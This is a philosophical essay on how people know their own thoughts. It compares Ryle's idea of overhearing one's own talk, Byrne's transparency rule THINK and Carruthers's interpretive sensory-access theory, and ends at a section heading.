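Ryle thinks people do listen to themselves. Just after discussing serial operations, he writes that our knowledge of other people and of ourselves depends on noticing how they and we behave, and that we learn most from unstudied talk, which is "spontaneous, frank and unprepared". People address some of this talk to others and some, mostly in silence, to themselves.

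### Talk that discloses a frame of mind

People often hold things back or say what they don't mean, but Ryle points out that this takes trouble, because the normal response is to speak openly. Nobody could learn to fake open conversation without first knowing what it was like. On his view, saying the first thing that comes to one's lips takes no virtue, whereas honesty and candour are sophisticated traits that a person can have only after learning about insincerity and reticence. He also distinguishes unstudied talk from that of judges, preachers and astronomers, who weigh their words.

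In one of Ryle's examples, a man annoyed by a knot in his shoelace tugs at the lace and, if he has learned to talk, also says something fretful about it. His remark is about the lace, not his annoyance. But annoyed people are in the frame of mind to make such remarks, so anyone who hears it can tell that he is annoyed. Similarly, a lorry driver who urgently asks for the road to London shows that he is anxious to find it, although he is only asking for directions. Ryle says much the same about avowals such as "I want" and "I hate", whose grammar makes them look like reports.

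He also denies that such remarks are effects of the frame of mind because, he says, a frame of mind is not an incident. Someone who thinks that annoyance is a brain state that causes both the tugging and the remark will disagree, but can still accept that the remark reveals the man's annoyance without reporting anything about him.

Speech is easier to interpret than most behaviour, because people learn to talk in order to make themselves understood. When someone is guarded, a listener has to work out what they would otherwise have said and why they are being careful. Ryle compares this to finding out what is in a sealed book, and argues that it takes hypotheses and evidence that we don't need to read an open one. But he adds in passing that people often don't know whether talk is guarded, "even in the avowals we make to ourselves". This is a large concession, because someone who silently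 tells themselves "I don't mind" may be keeping something back, and would then need hypotheses and evidence to interpret their own talk, just as they would for anyone else's.

Ryle writes that "we eavesdrop on our own voiced utterances and our own silent monologues." When we notice what we say, we prepare ourselves for the new task of describing the frame of mind that our words disclose. He thinks people learn to do this by discussing what others have said and by reading novels. He accepts that he can't overhear anyone else's silent talk, but adds that he can't read their diary either if they write it in cipher or lock it up.

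The comparison with the diary makes privacy look like a matter of circumstance, because a friend who found the key could read the diary exactly as its owner does. This helps explain why Byrne says Ryle can be read as denying that people have peculiar access to their own minds.

### How the two passages fit together

After discussing how people judge characters and motives, including their own, Ryle introduces serial operations by saying there is a further sense of "know", in which people know what they are doing, thinking or feeling at the moment. In the passage on serial operations, he explains how someone knows that they are in the middle of a sum, and in the eavesdropping passage, how they find out what mood they are in or what they want.

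Suppose that someone working out 17 × 24 in their head silently says, "Who cares?" halfway through. They don't need this remark to know that they have multiplied 17 by 20 and are now multiplying it by 4. But if they notice the remark, they may realise that they are bored, or that they resent the friend who set them the problem.

In Ryle's example, a man whistling "Tipperary" may know that he is whistling it without knowing that he does it to look calm. He may also know that he is pretending to be calm without knowing that the tremors he is hiding come from a guilty conscience. He only has to pay attention as he whistles to know the tune, but he would have to study himself much as he might study somebody else to find out the rest.

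Ryle deliberately avoids the word "think" in the eavesdropping passage. He explains that we tend to keep the verb for the careful utterances that make up theories and policies. Children learn to chat in the nursery, but they have to go to school to learn even the rudiments of theorising. He calls chat "no kind of work", unlike mental arithmetic, which children learn in lessons. So the passage doesn't say that people find out what they are thinking, in this strict sense, by overhearing themselves, and philosophers who credit Ryle with that view have extended what he wrote.

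The two passages would still conflict if he meant that all self-knowledge depends on noticing one's own behaviour, because he says a person can be alive to a task without monitoring it. But his own examples of serial operations include uttering a sentence and listening to one. The multiplier keeps track of saying "Who cares?" while saying it, and needs to take notice of the remark only to learn what it discloses. An eavesdropper must likewise keep their place in what they hear. If they could do this only by overhearing themselves listen, they would need to overhear that listening too, and so on. Eavesdropping therefore relies on the ability the earlier passage describes and could not replace it.

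Some tension remains, because Ryle also says that people who act unprepared don't know at the time what they are doing, and unstudied talk is unprepared. Someone who blurts out an insult may be as startled as the person they insult. It seems best to treat this as a matter of degree. People have little to learn from listening to themselves when they are working through an argument, but may have a good deal to learn when they say whatever comes into their heads.

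This also helps with a puzzle raised by the philosopher Marta Jorba, which Gregory summarises in *Introduction to the Symposium on Inner Speech*. If people know that they intend to express a certain belief, then expressing it can't teach them that they hold it. If they don't know that they hold it, it is hard to see how they could intend to express it. The man with the shoelace avoids the puzzle because he never intended to express his annoyance, so he can learn of it from his own remark. But the puzzle still arises for the person doing the multiplication, who does intend the steps of the sum.

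### Byrne's rule

Alex Byrne applies the idea of overhearing to thinking itself. According to Bar-On and Ochs, he likes the economy of Ryle's approach, which explains self-knowledge by abilities people already use to find out about other things. But he thinks Ryle pays too little attention to privileged access, people's advantage over others in knowing their own minds. He therefore combines overhearing with transparency, so that people learn about their own minds by considering something that doesn't appear to be mental.

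Byrne states his account in terms of rules for forming beliefs. *Eyes Directed Outward* (Conlan, Merlo and Wright 2020), a review of Byrne's *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), gives a simple example: if the doorbell rings, believe that there is someone at the door. A person follows this rule if they believe that someone is at the door because they recognise that the bell is ringing. If they merely believe that it is ringing, and may be wrong, they are only trying to follow the rule.

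Byrne's rule for belief is "If p, believe that you believe that p." Anyone who tries to follow it will correctly conclude that they believe p, even if they are mistaken about p, because they have to believe p to apply the rule. Byrne calls such a rule strongly self-verifying. It has this property even though it looks like terrible reasoning, since most facts are no evidence that any particular person believes them.

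For thinking, he proposed a rule in 2011 that he calls THINK. Bar-On and Ochs quote it as follows.

> "If the inner voice speaks about x, believe that you are thinking about x."

Byrne's rule uses the phrase "the inner voice" rather than "my inner voice". If people had to recognise the voice as their own inner speech to use the rule, they would already need some knowledge of their own minds, and the rule is supposed to explain how they get such knowledge. So on Byrne's account, they attend to the voice roughly as they might to a voice on the radio.

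Strictly speaking, though, he thinks there is no inner voice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason is that the head contains only representations of the sounds of words, not sounds or voices. These representations make it seem that a voice is speaking. To follow THINK, someone would have to know that the inner voice was speaking about, say, water. Nobody can know this if there is no voice, so nobody can follow the rule.

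Byrne holds that people can still try to follow the rule, and that trying is enough to give them knowledge. When someone seems to hear an inner voice speaking about water, they are very likely to be thinking about water. Their belief that they are is therefore very likely to be true, even though they reach it through a false belief about a voice. It seems that knowledge can sometimes rest on a false premise, though some philosophers deny this. For example, a person who believes that the sun goes round the earth can still learn that it is midday by judging that the sun has climbed as high as it will go.

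Byrne intends the account to explain both peculiar and privileged access. It explains peculiar access because only Kylie can hear, or seem to hear, her inner voice. To explain privileged access, Byrne compares THINK with a rule that other people might use: if Kylie speaks about x, believe that Kylie is thinking about x. People who follow this rule may mishear her or mistake somebody else's voice for hers. Byrne thinks Kylie is much less exposed to such errors. Even if she mistook a voice in the room talking about water for her inner voice, she would probably still be right that she was thinking about water, because she couldn't understand the words without thinking about it.

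In his 2018 book, Byrne restates the rule in terms of special propositions of inner speech, which he regards as degraded versions of the propositions of outer speech. Roughly, if such a proposition holds and the inner speech is about some object, people should believe that they are thinking about that object. This relies on inner speech having a distinctive kind of content, which people could accept only if they got it from inner speech. Conlan and colleagues doubt this because inner speech may have the same contents as belief. If silently saying that Vienna is in Austria has the same content as believing it, people can't tell from the content alone that they are saying it. They would have to look inward, which the appeal to transparency was meant to avoid.

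Conlan and colleagues also deny that anyone follows Byrne's rule for belief. There are countless truths that people believe without forming the belief that they believe them, and nobody feels at fault for this. The same objection applies to THINK, because people can talk to themselves for an hour without forming any belief about what they are thinking. Byrne could reply that people use the rule only when the question comes up, such as when a friend asks. This seems reasonable, but it is still unclear why someone who consults the inner voice should draw the conclusion they do.

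A newsreader who mentions water gives listeners no reason to conclude that they are thinking about water. Their inner voice seems to give them no better reason if they take it to be just a voice. If they take it to be their own silent talk, the conclusion is sensible, but they already know something about their own minds. Byrne would presumably choose the first option and say that the resulting beliefs are knowledge because they are so reliably true, however odd the reasoning. Conlan and colleagues reject the parallel defence of his rule for belief because they hold that a belief reached by irrational inference isn't knowledge, even if it could hardly have been false. Those who think reliability is enough for knowledge will be less troubled by this objection.

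### Reciting and thinking

Johannes Roessler objects that THINK produces false positives. In his example, which Bar-On and Ochs discuss, someone silently recites a war poem. Their inner speech is about war, but they may not be thinking about it. Ryle himself made a similar point in "Thinking and Saying" (1972). He imagines Pythagoras talking to himself without thinking, letting his mind wander as he recites under his breath a mixture of anecdotes, Spanish proverbs, lines from Shakespeare and bits of the multiplication table.

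Byrne might reply that anyone who understands the poem must be thinking about war while reciting it. That may be true of a new poem, but people can sing a song they have known since childhood without thinking about what the words mean.

A better reply is that privileged access only requires people to do better in their own case than others do. Kylie can recite war poems aloud as well as silently, so the rule other people apply to her speech fails in the same way, and they may also mishear her. If people don't recite very often, the rule could still give them knowledge most of the time.

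But the example also raises doubts about whether people use the rule at all. Someone who silently recites a war poem usually knows that they are reciting and doesn't conclude that they are pondering war. If they learned what they were thinking by applying THINK, we would expect them to make this mistake quite often. Byrne could say that they recognise the poem, perhaps by its rhythm, and so don't apply the rule.

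That reply works less well for the multiplication table. Suppose the multiplier silently says "four seventeens are sixty-eight" as a step in the sum, again to check the result, and once more on the bus home because it has stuck in their head. An eavesdropper would hear the same words each time. Yet the multiplier can say whether they are calculating, checking or just repeating the words, and it is unclear how they could know this from what they overheard.

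Even when THINK gives a true answer, it supplies only a topic. The multiplier might learn from the rule that they are thinking about 17, or about 68, but not that they are multiplying or that they have finished one part of the sum. The rule also doesn't distinguish pondering from daydreaming. Two people whose inner voices speak about lunch may both be thinking about lunch, though one is deciding what to eat and the other is remembering yesterday's soup. A source-based theorist could fill these gaps with other sources, such as memories of how the episode began, but then overheard speech would explain only part of what people know about their thinking.

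Roessler's other example is less of a problem for THINK. In it, someone imagines Margaret Thatcher saying that there is no such thing as society. They are thinking about a person who made this claim, and shouldn't conclude that they are thinking that it is true. But THINK concerns only what people are thinking about, and someone imagining Thatcher's remark is presumably thinking about society as well as her.

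The example would be a problem for a stronger rule, on which people conclude that they are thinking that something is so whenever the inner voice says it is. In Byrne's usage, thinking that something is so requires believing it, and the person imagining Thatcher may not believe what she said. Perhaps people could also use Byrne's rule for belief to check whether they believe it. Bar-On and Ochs report that Roessler himself thinks Byrne may be able to deal with the case.

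### Whether the rule verifies itself

Bar-On and Ochs present Byrne with a dilemma based on his remark that Kylie would still be right if she mistook a voice in the room for her inner voice, because understanding words about water requires her to think about water. This suggests that anyone who tries to follow THINK makes its conclusion true by trying, much as people make "I am speaking now" true by saying it. They would be right about what they were thinking without having discovered anything.

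Inner speech would also play no special role. Bar-On and Ochs propose a rival rule: if Kylie speaks about x, believe that *you* are thinking about x. If a rule works because using it always makes its conclusion true, this one should work as well as THINK. It should work even better in one respect, because Kylie has a real voice and people can follow the rule rather than only try to. A rule about the words on a page should work too. Bar-On and Ochs think that people sometimes use such rules. When a friend asks what they are thinking about, someone who has just put down a philosophy paper may name its subject without having said anything to themselves.

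The alternative is to treat THINK as a real inference, from what the voice speaks about to what the person is thinking about. Inner speech then serves as evidence, but the conclusion can be false, and the war poem raises doubts about how often that happens.

Byrne denies that the rule is self-verifying, writing that the beliefs people form by trying to follow it are "not absolutely guaranteed to be true". His reason, given in correspondence with Bar-On and Ochs, is that thinking is an episode, and people can believe that the inner voice is speaking about something without any such episode taking place. Bar-On and Ochs find this puzzling because, they argue, a person using the rule must judge at that moment that the voice is speaking about x, and making this judgement already involves thinking about x.

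They seem right about someone who applies the rule deliberately. But they also allow that the inference may be tacit, and it is much less clear that a tacit inference requires a judgement at a particular moment. So Byrne's answer is less puzzling than they suggest, though it works only if people usually apply the rule without noticing.

Even if the rule did verify itself, it might not answer the question people want to ask. Suppose the multiplier is absorbed in the sum while a newsreader on the radio is talking about floods, and the friend asks what the multiplier is thinking about. If the multiplier applies a self-verifying rule to the newsreader's words, they will conclude that they are thinking about floods, and by then they will be. But the friend wanted to know what was on the multiplier's mind while they were staring at the wall, and "floods" is the wrong answer. Silent words about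 seventeens would be a much better guide, because the multiplier was saying them before the friend asked.

So Byrne is better off with the inference, even though it can go wrong. But the inference requires inner speech. Frankfort (2024), in *Inner speech and the nature of conscious thought*, accepts that not everything we call thinking involves language, and some people seem to have little or no inner speech. Those people couldn't learn much about what they were thinking by using THINK.

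### Real speech and imagined speech

When Byrne says that there is strictly no inner voice, he takes a position in a wider dispute about what inner speech is. Daniel Gregory describes a near-consensus among philosophers that it is real speech, which people produce silently. The main alternative is that people who seem to talk to themselves are imagining speech, as they might imagine swimming, and that the silent words are only images of sounds. Gregory used to hold the majority view but has given it up.

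The difference affects whether silent words can be true. Gregory asks readers to say "I think, therefore I am" silently. If inner speech is real speech, they have said something true. If they have only imagined the sound of the sentence, their image may be more or less accurate, but it is neither true nor false.

The difference between real and imagined speech also matters for Ryle, who thought silent talk was real talk. The man who swears at his shoelace shows that he is annoyed because he really is swearing at it. An actor who speaks the same line on stage shows nothing about his own mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers use a similar contrast to argue for the majority view, that inner speech is real speech. They argue that inner speech seems to differ from imagined speech as an actor's own conversation differs from his lines. If they are wrong, and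 silent words are more like lines, we need to explain why overhearing them would tell people about their own frame of mind.

Roessler suggests an explanation. Someone is trying to remember the middle name of the philosopher J. L. Austin, and "Langshaw" comes to them. Even if they only imagine saying it, they are trying to get the name right, so they will treat a wrong name as a mistake, just as if they had said it aloud. Gregory doubts that philosophers who think inner speech is real speech would count this as inner speech. If Roessler is right, though, we can learn about someone's thinking from the words they imagine because of what they are trying to do with those words. People can't learn this from the sound of the words, since they could imagine "Langshaw" in the same way while picturing a schoolteacher reading out a register.

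Byrne's account depends less on this issue, since it needs only the appearance of a voice. But if real speech can be silent, the absence of sounds in the head doesn't show that there is no inner speech. People might then have something to recognise, and they could follow a version of THINK instead of merely trying to.

Gregory argues that the consensus owes too much to two theories from outside philosophy. One comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that young children talk aloud to themselves, and that at about seven or eight this talk goes "underground" and becomes inner speech. Gregory replies that even if inner speech replaces talking aloud at that age, it needn't be the same kind of thing. Psychologists would observe the same pattern if children started to imagine speech at the age when they stopped talking aloud to themselves.

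On the other theory, inner speech occurs when the brain prepares to say something aloud and then stops, so that its prediction of the sound becomes conscious. This makes it hard to explain how people notice slips in their inner speech, because the brain is supposed to detect slips by comparing the predicted sound with the actual one, and silent speech has no actual sound. Gregory thinks the theory has promise but is far from settled.

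Both sides might be partly right. Gregory describes a proposal that compares inner speech to a photograph of the Hollywood sign, which is a picture of a word but also contains that word. Silent words might likewise be both words and images of words. Peter Langland-Hassan finds several differences between the two cases but doesn't rule the proposal out.

### What silent words leave out

Someone who learns what they are thinking from their inner speech has to know what the words mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez-Manrique object that sentences often don't fully determine what is meant. "Jane's cup is full" could be about a cup Jane owns or one she is only using, and the cup could be full of liquid or of coins. Someone who silently says the sentence to themselves normally has no doubt about which is meant.

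Talk that people address to themselves may leave even more out. Vygotsky thought that much of it would be incomprehensible to others because it omits whatever is obvious to the speaker. Gregory quotes one of Vygotsky's cases, in which a boy aged five and a half broke his pencil point while drawing a streetcar. He muttered, "It's broken", put the pencil aside, and used watercolours to paint a broken streetcar after an accident. Someone who heard only the words couldn't tell whether he meant the pencil or the streetcar. The boy presumably knew, and he could have made the same remark silently.

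A source-based theorist can reply that people always have more evidence than the words alone, since the boy could also see the pencil in his hand. Peter Carruthers accepts something like this, and treats inner speech as one of several kinds of evidence that people use to interpret themselves.

Byrne can't adopt this reply so easily, because a person must identify what the voice is speaking about before using THINK. When people hear someone else say "It's broken", they often work out what "it" is from what the speaker seems to be attending to. If the boy had to do the same for his own remark, he would first have to find out what he was attending to, which is very like what the rule was supposed to help him find out.

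Byrne could say instead, as several philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy do, that inner speech represents both the sound of a sentence and its meaning. The boy would then not need to interpret "it", because he would already be thinking about the pencil when he said "It's broken". But he would have to draw on that thought to understand his own remark.

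## Carruthers on interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who draws heavily on cognitive science, accepts that people have to interpret their own silent words, and thinks they do it in much the same way as they interpret other people's. He set out this view, which he calls the interpretive sensory-access theory, in a 2009 article, *How We Know Our Own Minds*, and developed it in a book, *The Opacity of Mind* (2011).

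### One faculty for every mind

Psychologists use "mindreading" for the everyday ability to tell what other people want, believe or intend from what they do and say. Carruthers holds that a single mental faculty gives people both this ability and all their knowledge of their own judgements, decisions, beliefs and intentions, which philosophers call propositional attitudes.

The theory depends on what reaches the mindreading faculty. Carruthers relies on a model of the mind in which many specialised systems work separately and the brain "broadcasts" some of their results to all of them. He argues that it broadcasts only sensory material that the person is attending to, which includes what they see and hear, visual images, feelings and inner speech. Judgements and decisions aren't sensory, so the faculty never receives them and has to infer them from what it does receive.

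In one of Carruthers's examples, someone sitting quietly becomes aware of deciding to fetch a book. They haven't moved, so they have no behaviour to interpret, but his theory still offers a possible explanation of how they become aware of the decision.

1. The person decides to fetch the book, without being conscious of the decision.
2. The decision leads them to picture the book on its shelf, or to say silently, "I'll get that book."
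3. The brain broadcasts the image and the words.
4. The language system works out what the words mean. The mindreading faculty combines this with other information, such as that the person was trying to remember a passage from the book, and concludes that they have decided to fetch it.
5. The person believes that they have decided to fetch the book, and doesn't notice that they inferred it.

The last step needs explaining, because people often notice when they are interpreting someone else. Carruthers, in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive ...*, a summary of his book, suggests that the faculty uses two shortcuts. If someone thinks they are in a mental state, it assumes that they are, and if they think they are not, it assumes that they are not. With other people, the faculty also allows for deceit, and when its first interpretation looks doubtful, it prompts a slower search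 for alternatives. In one's own case, the shortcuts leave no room for doubt, so the first interpretation stands. This theory predicts the multiplier's blank look at "How do you know?"

Carruthers makes an exception for sensory states. He thinks people can know without interpretation that they are seeing or picturing something, and whether a feeling is pleasant. Byrne, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds this part underdeveloped. The mindreading faculty may receive the information that there is a red tomato nearby, but this doesn't establish that the person sees it, since they might be feeling it in their hand. Similarly, if the faculty receives only the words "I'll get that book" from inner speech, it still has to establish that the person said them, and said them silently. Langland-Hassan (2009), in *Metacognition without introspection*, argues that Carruthers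 doesn't need the exception, because the faculty could attribute sensory states to oneself without special introspective access. That would make the theory simpler, but the inner speech that was supposed to be evidence for interpretation would itself need to be interpreted.

### Decisions that never become conscious

Carruthers denies that the silent words "I'll get that book" are themselves a decision, and so denies that anyone aware of the words is thereby aware of deciding. A decision settles what to do, and he thinks no silent sentence can settle anything by itself. Peters (2013), in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*, explains the argument with a smoker who silently says, "I'll stop smoking." The sentence will change nothing unless the smoker understands it, takes it to apply to themselves and has decided to carry it out. So it has its effect only because of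 attitudes that are not conscious.

The same reasoning applies to judgements. When the multiplier silently says "four seventeens are sixty-eight", the words are conscious, but the judgement that 17 × 4 is 68 is not. The words are evidence of the judgement, and fairly good evidence if the multiplier isn't just repeating a phrase. Carruthers concludes that people never know their judgements and decisions directly. In a 2018 interview with Scientific American, he accepted that people are conscious of their thoughts in the everyday sense, in which "I just had a thought" refers to words or images. But he said that thoughts in the stricter sense, such as judgements, intentions and goals, never become conscious.

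The smoker shows that saying the words isn't enough for deciding, but with the right background, saying them may still be how someone decides. A signature on a contract has no effect unless the signatory is an adult and the law recognises the agreement, yet people still make contracts by signing them. Carruthers could reply that the background plays a larger part in the smoker's case. If the words work only because the smoker already wants to do whatever they have told themselves they will do, then that desire settles the matter, not the silent sentence. The strength of this reply depends on whether a decision must settle things entirely on its own, and few ordinary decisions seem to do that.

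### The disagreement with Byrne

People who follow Byrne's rule THINK learn only what they are thinking about. On Carruthers's account, the mindreading faculty must also identify the attitude behind the words. It can conclude that a person has decided to fetch a book, not just that they are thinking about one. It can also use the circumstances to distinguish calculating from checking, or from having a phrase stuck in one's head, even if the silent words are the same.

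But this makes error easier than it is with THINK, because people can easily understand "I'll stop smoking" without having decided to stop.

The two also disagree about belief. On Byrne's view, someone can find out whether they believe that whales are mammals by considering whether whales are mammals. Carruthers objects that considering the question must produce either a silent sentence or a judgement with no sensory content. If it produces a sentence, he thinks Byrne's account becomes one on which people express their beliefs. If it produces a judgement, the person would need an inner sense to detect it before they could apply Byrne's rule.

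Byrne replies that someone who hears the kettle whistling can infer that the water is boiling without first detecting their own belief about the kettle. People can reason from a premise without knowing that they believe it, so they can reason from "whales are mammals" to "I believe that whales are mammals". This seems to answer the charge of inner sense, but it doesn't show that the inference is sensible, which was the original difficulty with Byrne's rule.

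Carruthers explains such cases in a reply to the philosopher Fernández, who pointed out that he knows he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter although he has done nothing that he could interpret. Carruthers answers that a person who is asked the question searches their memory for information about Jupiter, and their language system then produces "I believe there are no clowns on Jupiter". They don't need a belief about their own belief to say this. They learn what they believe by hearing themselves say it, aloud or silently.

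This is a large concession to the ability-based account. On this view, people can usually report a belief correctly before they have interpreted anything, because the report comes from the belief itself. Interpretation explains only how they then form a belief about that belief. If the multiplier's "I'm doing the sevens" comes about in the same way, then the ability to do the sum, not overhearing, explains why the report is correct.

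Fernández also asks how anyone could be entitled to infer their beliefs from their inner speech, unless they had checked in the past that the two agree. To check, they would need some other access to their beliefs. Carruthers replies that people learn what others believe from their speech without first checking that the two agree. He holds that beliefs formed by interpretation are knowledge if the interpretive process is generally reliable, whether or not anyone has confirmed that it is.

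### How much better people know themselves

Carruthers often presents his theory as challenging the idea that people have special authority about their own thoughts. Byrne thinks that the title *The Opacity of Mind* exaggerates the challenge. People could rely on interpretation and still have privileged access, since evidence about their own thoughts might be much easier to get than evidence about other people's. The theory rules out only infallibility, which few philosophers now accept.

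Carruthers regards this as too weak a notion of authority. He asks whether anyone would call people authoritative if they were right about themselves 25 per cent of the time and about others 20 per cent of the time. By "authority" he means that other people can't normally overrule what someone says about their own attitudes, and he denies that people have authority in this sense. Whether people are more reliable about themselves than about others is, for him, an open empirical question. So the theory implies that a friend with enough evidence could be entitled to correct the multiplier, but not that the multiplier is likely to be wrong.

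The philosopher Georges Rey doubts that the evidence Carruthers allows could make people even as reliable about their own thoughts as they seem to be. He imagines lying awake with an ache in his leg, an advertising jingle in his head, images of Paris, and a sudden memory of a minor encounter with a neighbour. He would struggle to work out what he was thinking from these alone, yet he could be quite confident that he was looking forward to Paris and resenting the neighbour. Rey suggests that the mind attaches tags to its representations, much as a computer marks files with ".doc" or ".jpg", and that people use these tags to tell a hope from a doubt. His account is also source-based, but it relies on a source that other people can't have.

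Carruthers answers that someone lying in bed still has feelings, images and inner speech to interpret, and that these might well be enough. Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, adds some evidence from a pilot study in which people resting in a brain scanner reported no fewer images and other sensory experiences than usual, though he warns that the sample was very small. The finding also doesn't fully answer Rey's point that such experiences, however plentiful, leave open too many interpretations. An image of Paris could go with longing, dread or a plan to cancel the trip. The accompanying feeling would help to rule some of these out, but nobody has shown that it would usually be enough.

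### Sound and meaning

In *Inner Speech and Metacognition*, Peter Langland-Hassan raises a problem about how inner speech could reach the mindreading faculty in a usable form. He first argues that inner speech always represents the sounds of words. People use it to judge silently whether two words rhyme, and the sounds it represents seem to affect their memory. In one experiment, people correctly recalled sequences of similar-sounding words, such as "man cat cap map can", about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for sequences such as "pit day cow pen sup".

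But the mindreading faculty could do little with sounds alone, because it also needs the meanings of the words. Meanings aren't sensory, and Carruthers holds that the brain broadcasts only sensory states. So he proposes that the language system attaches, or "binds," a meaning to the sound, and that the brain broadcasts the two together as a single state. He compares this with vision, in which the concept of a dog becomes part of what someone sees when they watch a dog chasing a ball.

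Langland-Hassan argues that the comparison fails. When someone sees a brown dog, the brown thing is also the dog, so one state can represent it as both. But the sound of "dog" belongs to a word, not a dog, so binding the concept of a dog to that sound would be a mistake.

The state could instead represent the meaning as a property of the words. It would then represent an utterance as having a certain sound and as meaning, say, that Jones deserves justice. But that would be a thought about an utterance, whereas someone who silently says "Jones deserves justice" seems to be thinking about Jones.

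Carruthers could give up binding and say that inner speech consists of two states that occur together, one representing the sound and the other carrying the meaning. Langland-Hassan regards this as coherent, but it would mean that the brain can broadcast a state that isn't sensory. Carruthers would then have to explain why it can't broadcast judgements and decisions too, and he would lose his reason for saying that people have to infer them.

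A referee suggested that one could avoid the problem if the broadcast state represents only that something is a saying that Jones deserves justice, which is perhaps all the evidence the mindreading faculty needs. Langland-Hassan replies that people who hear a sentence don't usually represent it as a saying, and that silently saying "He forgot the bananas" doesn't feel like thinking about a saying. The referee's suggestion seems stronger than this reply allows, because a faculty that works out what people believe from what they say has to represent them as saying things, whatever it feels like to the person.

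A harder question is how people attach the right meaning to their silent sentences, which can be as ambiguous as "Jane's cup is full". Carruthers's shortcuts explain why people wouldn't notice an ambiguity in their own words, but not why they nearly always settle on the right meaning. He could appeal to the extra evidence people have in their own case. If he says instead that the meaning comes straight from the thought that produced the words, the faculty gets some of its information about what the person is thinking without interpretation.

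### Four models and their predictions

Carruthers argues that his theory best explains findings from across cognitive science, especially experiments in which people sincerely misreport their own attitudes. He does not base his case on introspection or on ordinary ways of talking. In the 2009 article, he also compares four models of how knowing one's own mind is related to knowing other minds. The models differ on whether someone could lose one kind of knowledge and keep the other.

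| Model | How people know minds | Could someone lose only self-knowledge? | Could someone lose only knowledge of others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms | One faculty detects one's own attitudes, and another works out other people's | Yes | Yes |
| One mechanism, two kinds of access | A single faculty interprets others but also has direct access to one's own attitudes | Yes, if the direct access fails | No |
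| Self-knowledge first | People detect their own attitudes, and understand others by imagining themselves in their place | No | Yes |
| Mindreading first (Carruthers) | A single faculty interprets everyone, using only sensory evidence | No | No |

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defend a model with separate mechanisms for knowing one's own thoughts and knowing other people's, and Alvin Goldman defends one on which self-knowledge comes first. Carruthers's own model makes the boldest prediction, because a clear case of someone losing either ability without the other would count against it.

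The prediction needs a qualification, because a person whose mindreading faculty was intact might still know little about their own mind if the faculty received too little information. Carruthers uses this to explain alexithymia, a condition in which people have trouble identifying their emotions. He attributes it to a fault in the mechanism by which people sense whether a feeling is good or bad, rather than in mindreading. He may be right, but then a patient who understands others and not themselves is a counterexample only if their inner speech, imagery and feelings are normal.

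Peters presents a patient who he thinks is a counterexample. In anarchic hand syndrome, one of a person's hands makes purposeful movements that the person didn't intend. During dinner, one woman's hand put leftover fish-bones in her mouth. In utilisation behaviour, people compulsively use whatever is in front of them, such as a toothbrush in a doctor's office, but see nothing odd in it. Peters argues that the mindreading faculty must be working in the first condition, since it detects that the movements don't fit the person's intentions. He thinks it is probably damaged in the second, partly because these patients explain themselves in strangely impersonal terms, such as "I thought this was the thing to do". But Peters's patient had an anarchic left hand and showed utilisation behaviour with his right, and a single faculty can't be both working and damaged.

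Rimkevičius admits that this is a difficult case, but replies that theories with a separate introspective mechanism can't easily explain it either. There is also some doubt about what the case shows, because the passage Peters quotes describes the patient only as troubled by his left hand and "unconcerned" about his right. Someone can be unconcerned about a movement without believing they intended it.

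Rimkevičius describes more systematic evidence from three studies of autism and autistic traits by Carruthers and his colleagues. In the first, non-autistic people with more autistic traits were worse at detecting lies than those with fewer, though no worse at other mindreading tasks. In the second, autistic people were worse at detecting lies than non-autistic people. The third found that, among both autistic and non-autistic people, those who did better at mindreading also did better on tasks that required them to judge their own uncertainty explicitly. It found no link between mindreading and performance on tasks that measured sensitivity to uncertainty indirectly, and autistic people did as well on these tasks as non-autistic people.

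These results fit the prediction that the two abilities decline together. They count against the first and third models in the table, which allow people to know their own minds normally even when they have difficulty knowing others'. The results are also consistent with the model with one mechanism and two kinds of access, because damage to its single faculty would impair both abilities. And judging how certain one is of an answer is rather different from knowing that one is halfway through a sum.

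The evidence about children and animals is less clear. When questioned directly, children begin to show that they understand their own false beliefs and other people's at about the same age, four. Carruthers also relied on non-verbal experiments suggesting that infants of about eighteen months, or younger, understand other people's false beliefs, but some of these experiments have since failed to replicate. Studies published in 2016 and 2017 found that great apes pass some tests of understanding others' false beliefs. Nobody has shown that apes can attribute false beliefs to themselves, although Carruthers predicts that an animal with either ability will have both. Rimkevičius suggests that animals may have evolved mindreading first and only later applied it to themselves.

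Rimkevičius concludes that the theory has remained consistent with the evidence over its first decade and has led to new research. He is probably right, but he tests the theory by asking whether it can give a reasonable answer to each difficulty, and its rivals can often do that too. Rey, for example, explains people's mistakes about themselves by saying that they weren't attending to their inner tags.

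### Spectators of their own reasoning

If Carruthers is right, the multiplier finds out what they have judged by hearing themselves say it. According to a piece on Oxford University Press's blog, you can "hear yourself as deciding", but your access to the decision is as indirect as your access to someone else's. Critics can object that this makes people spectators of their own reasoning, who can only predict what they will do next. When a friend asks the multiplier what they will do after the fours, they can answer by deciding to check the 340, even if they haven't thought about it yet. They don't seem to wait for signs of what they have decided.

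Carruthers can reply that the person who hears the words also produces them. In *Mental actions*, a post about his book *Explaining Our Actions* (2025), he treats inner speech, mental rehearsal and reasoning about the future as things that people do. He argues that even mind-wandering, which many philosophers regard as clearly passive, is made up of actions, and that unconscious decisions change its topic. On this view, the person multiplying does the sum, decides to check the 340 and says so, and is a spectator only of the signs that these decisions leave in consciousness.

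This answers the complaint that nobody is in charge of the reasoning, but it means giving up conscious agency. Carruthers accepts that, since he has said that conscious agency does not exist. Shepherd argues in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding* that Carruthers hasn't established that people never consciously decide to act.

The reply also leaves a difficulty about timing. The multiplier has to keep track of having done the twenties to go on to the fours, and Carruthers can't plausibly say that they wait at each step to hear what they have done. He can say that unconscious systems keep track of their place and also produce the words "now the fours". But then the multiplier is already using their place in the sum to guide what they do, and can already say where they are, before they interpret any words. Carruthers would deny that this counts as knowing what they are thinking, because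 they have not yet formed a belief about their own mind, but Ryle would count it as knowing. And when the multiplier says, "Next I'll add them up," they seem to know what comes next because they intend to do it, whether or not they have said anything to themselves.

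## Knowing one's thoughts through one's intentions

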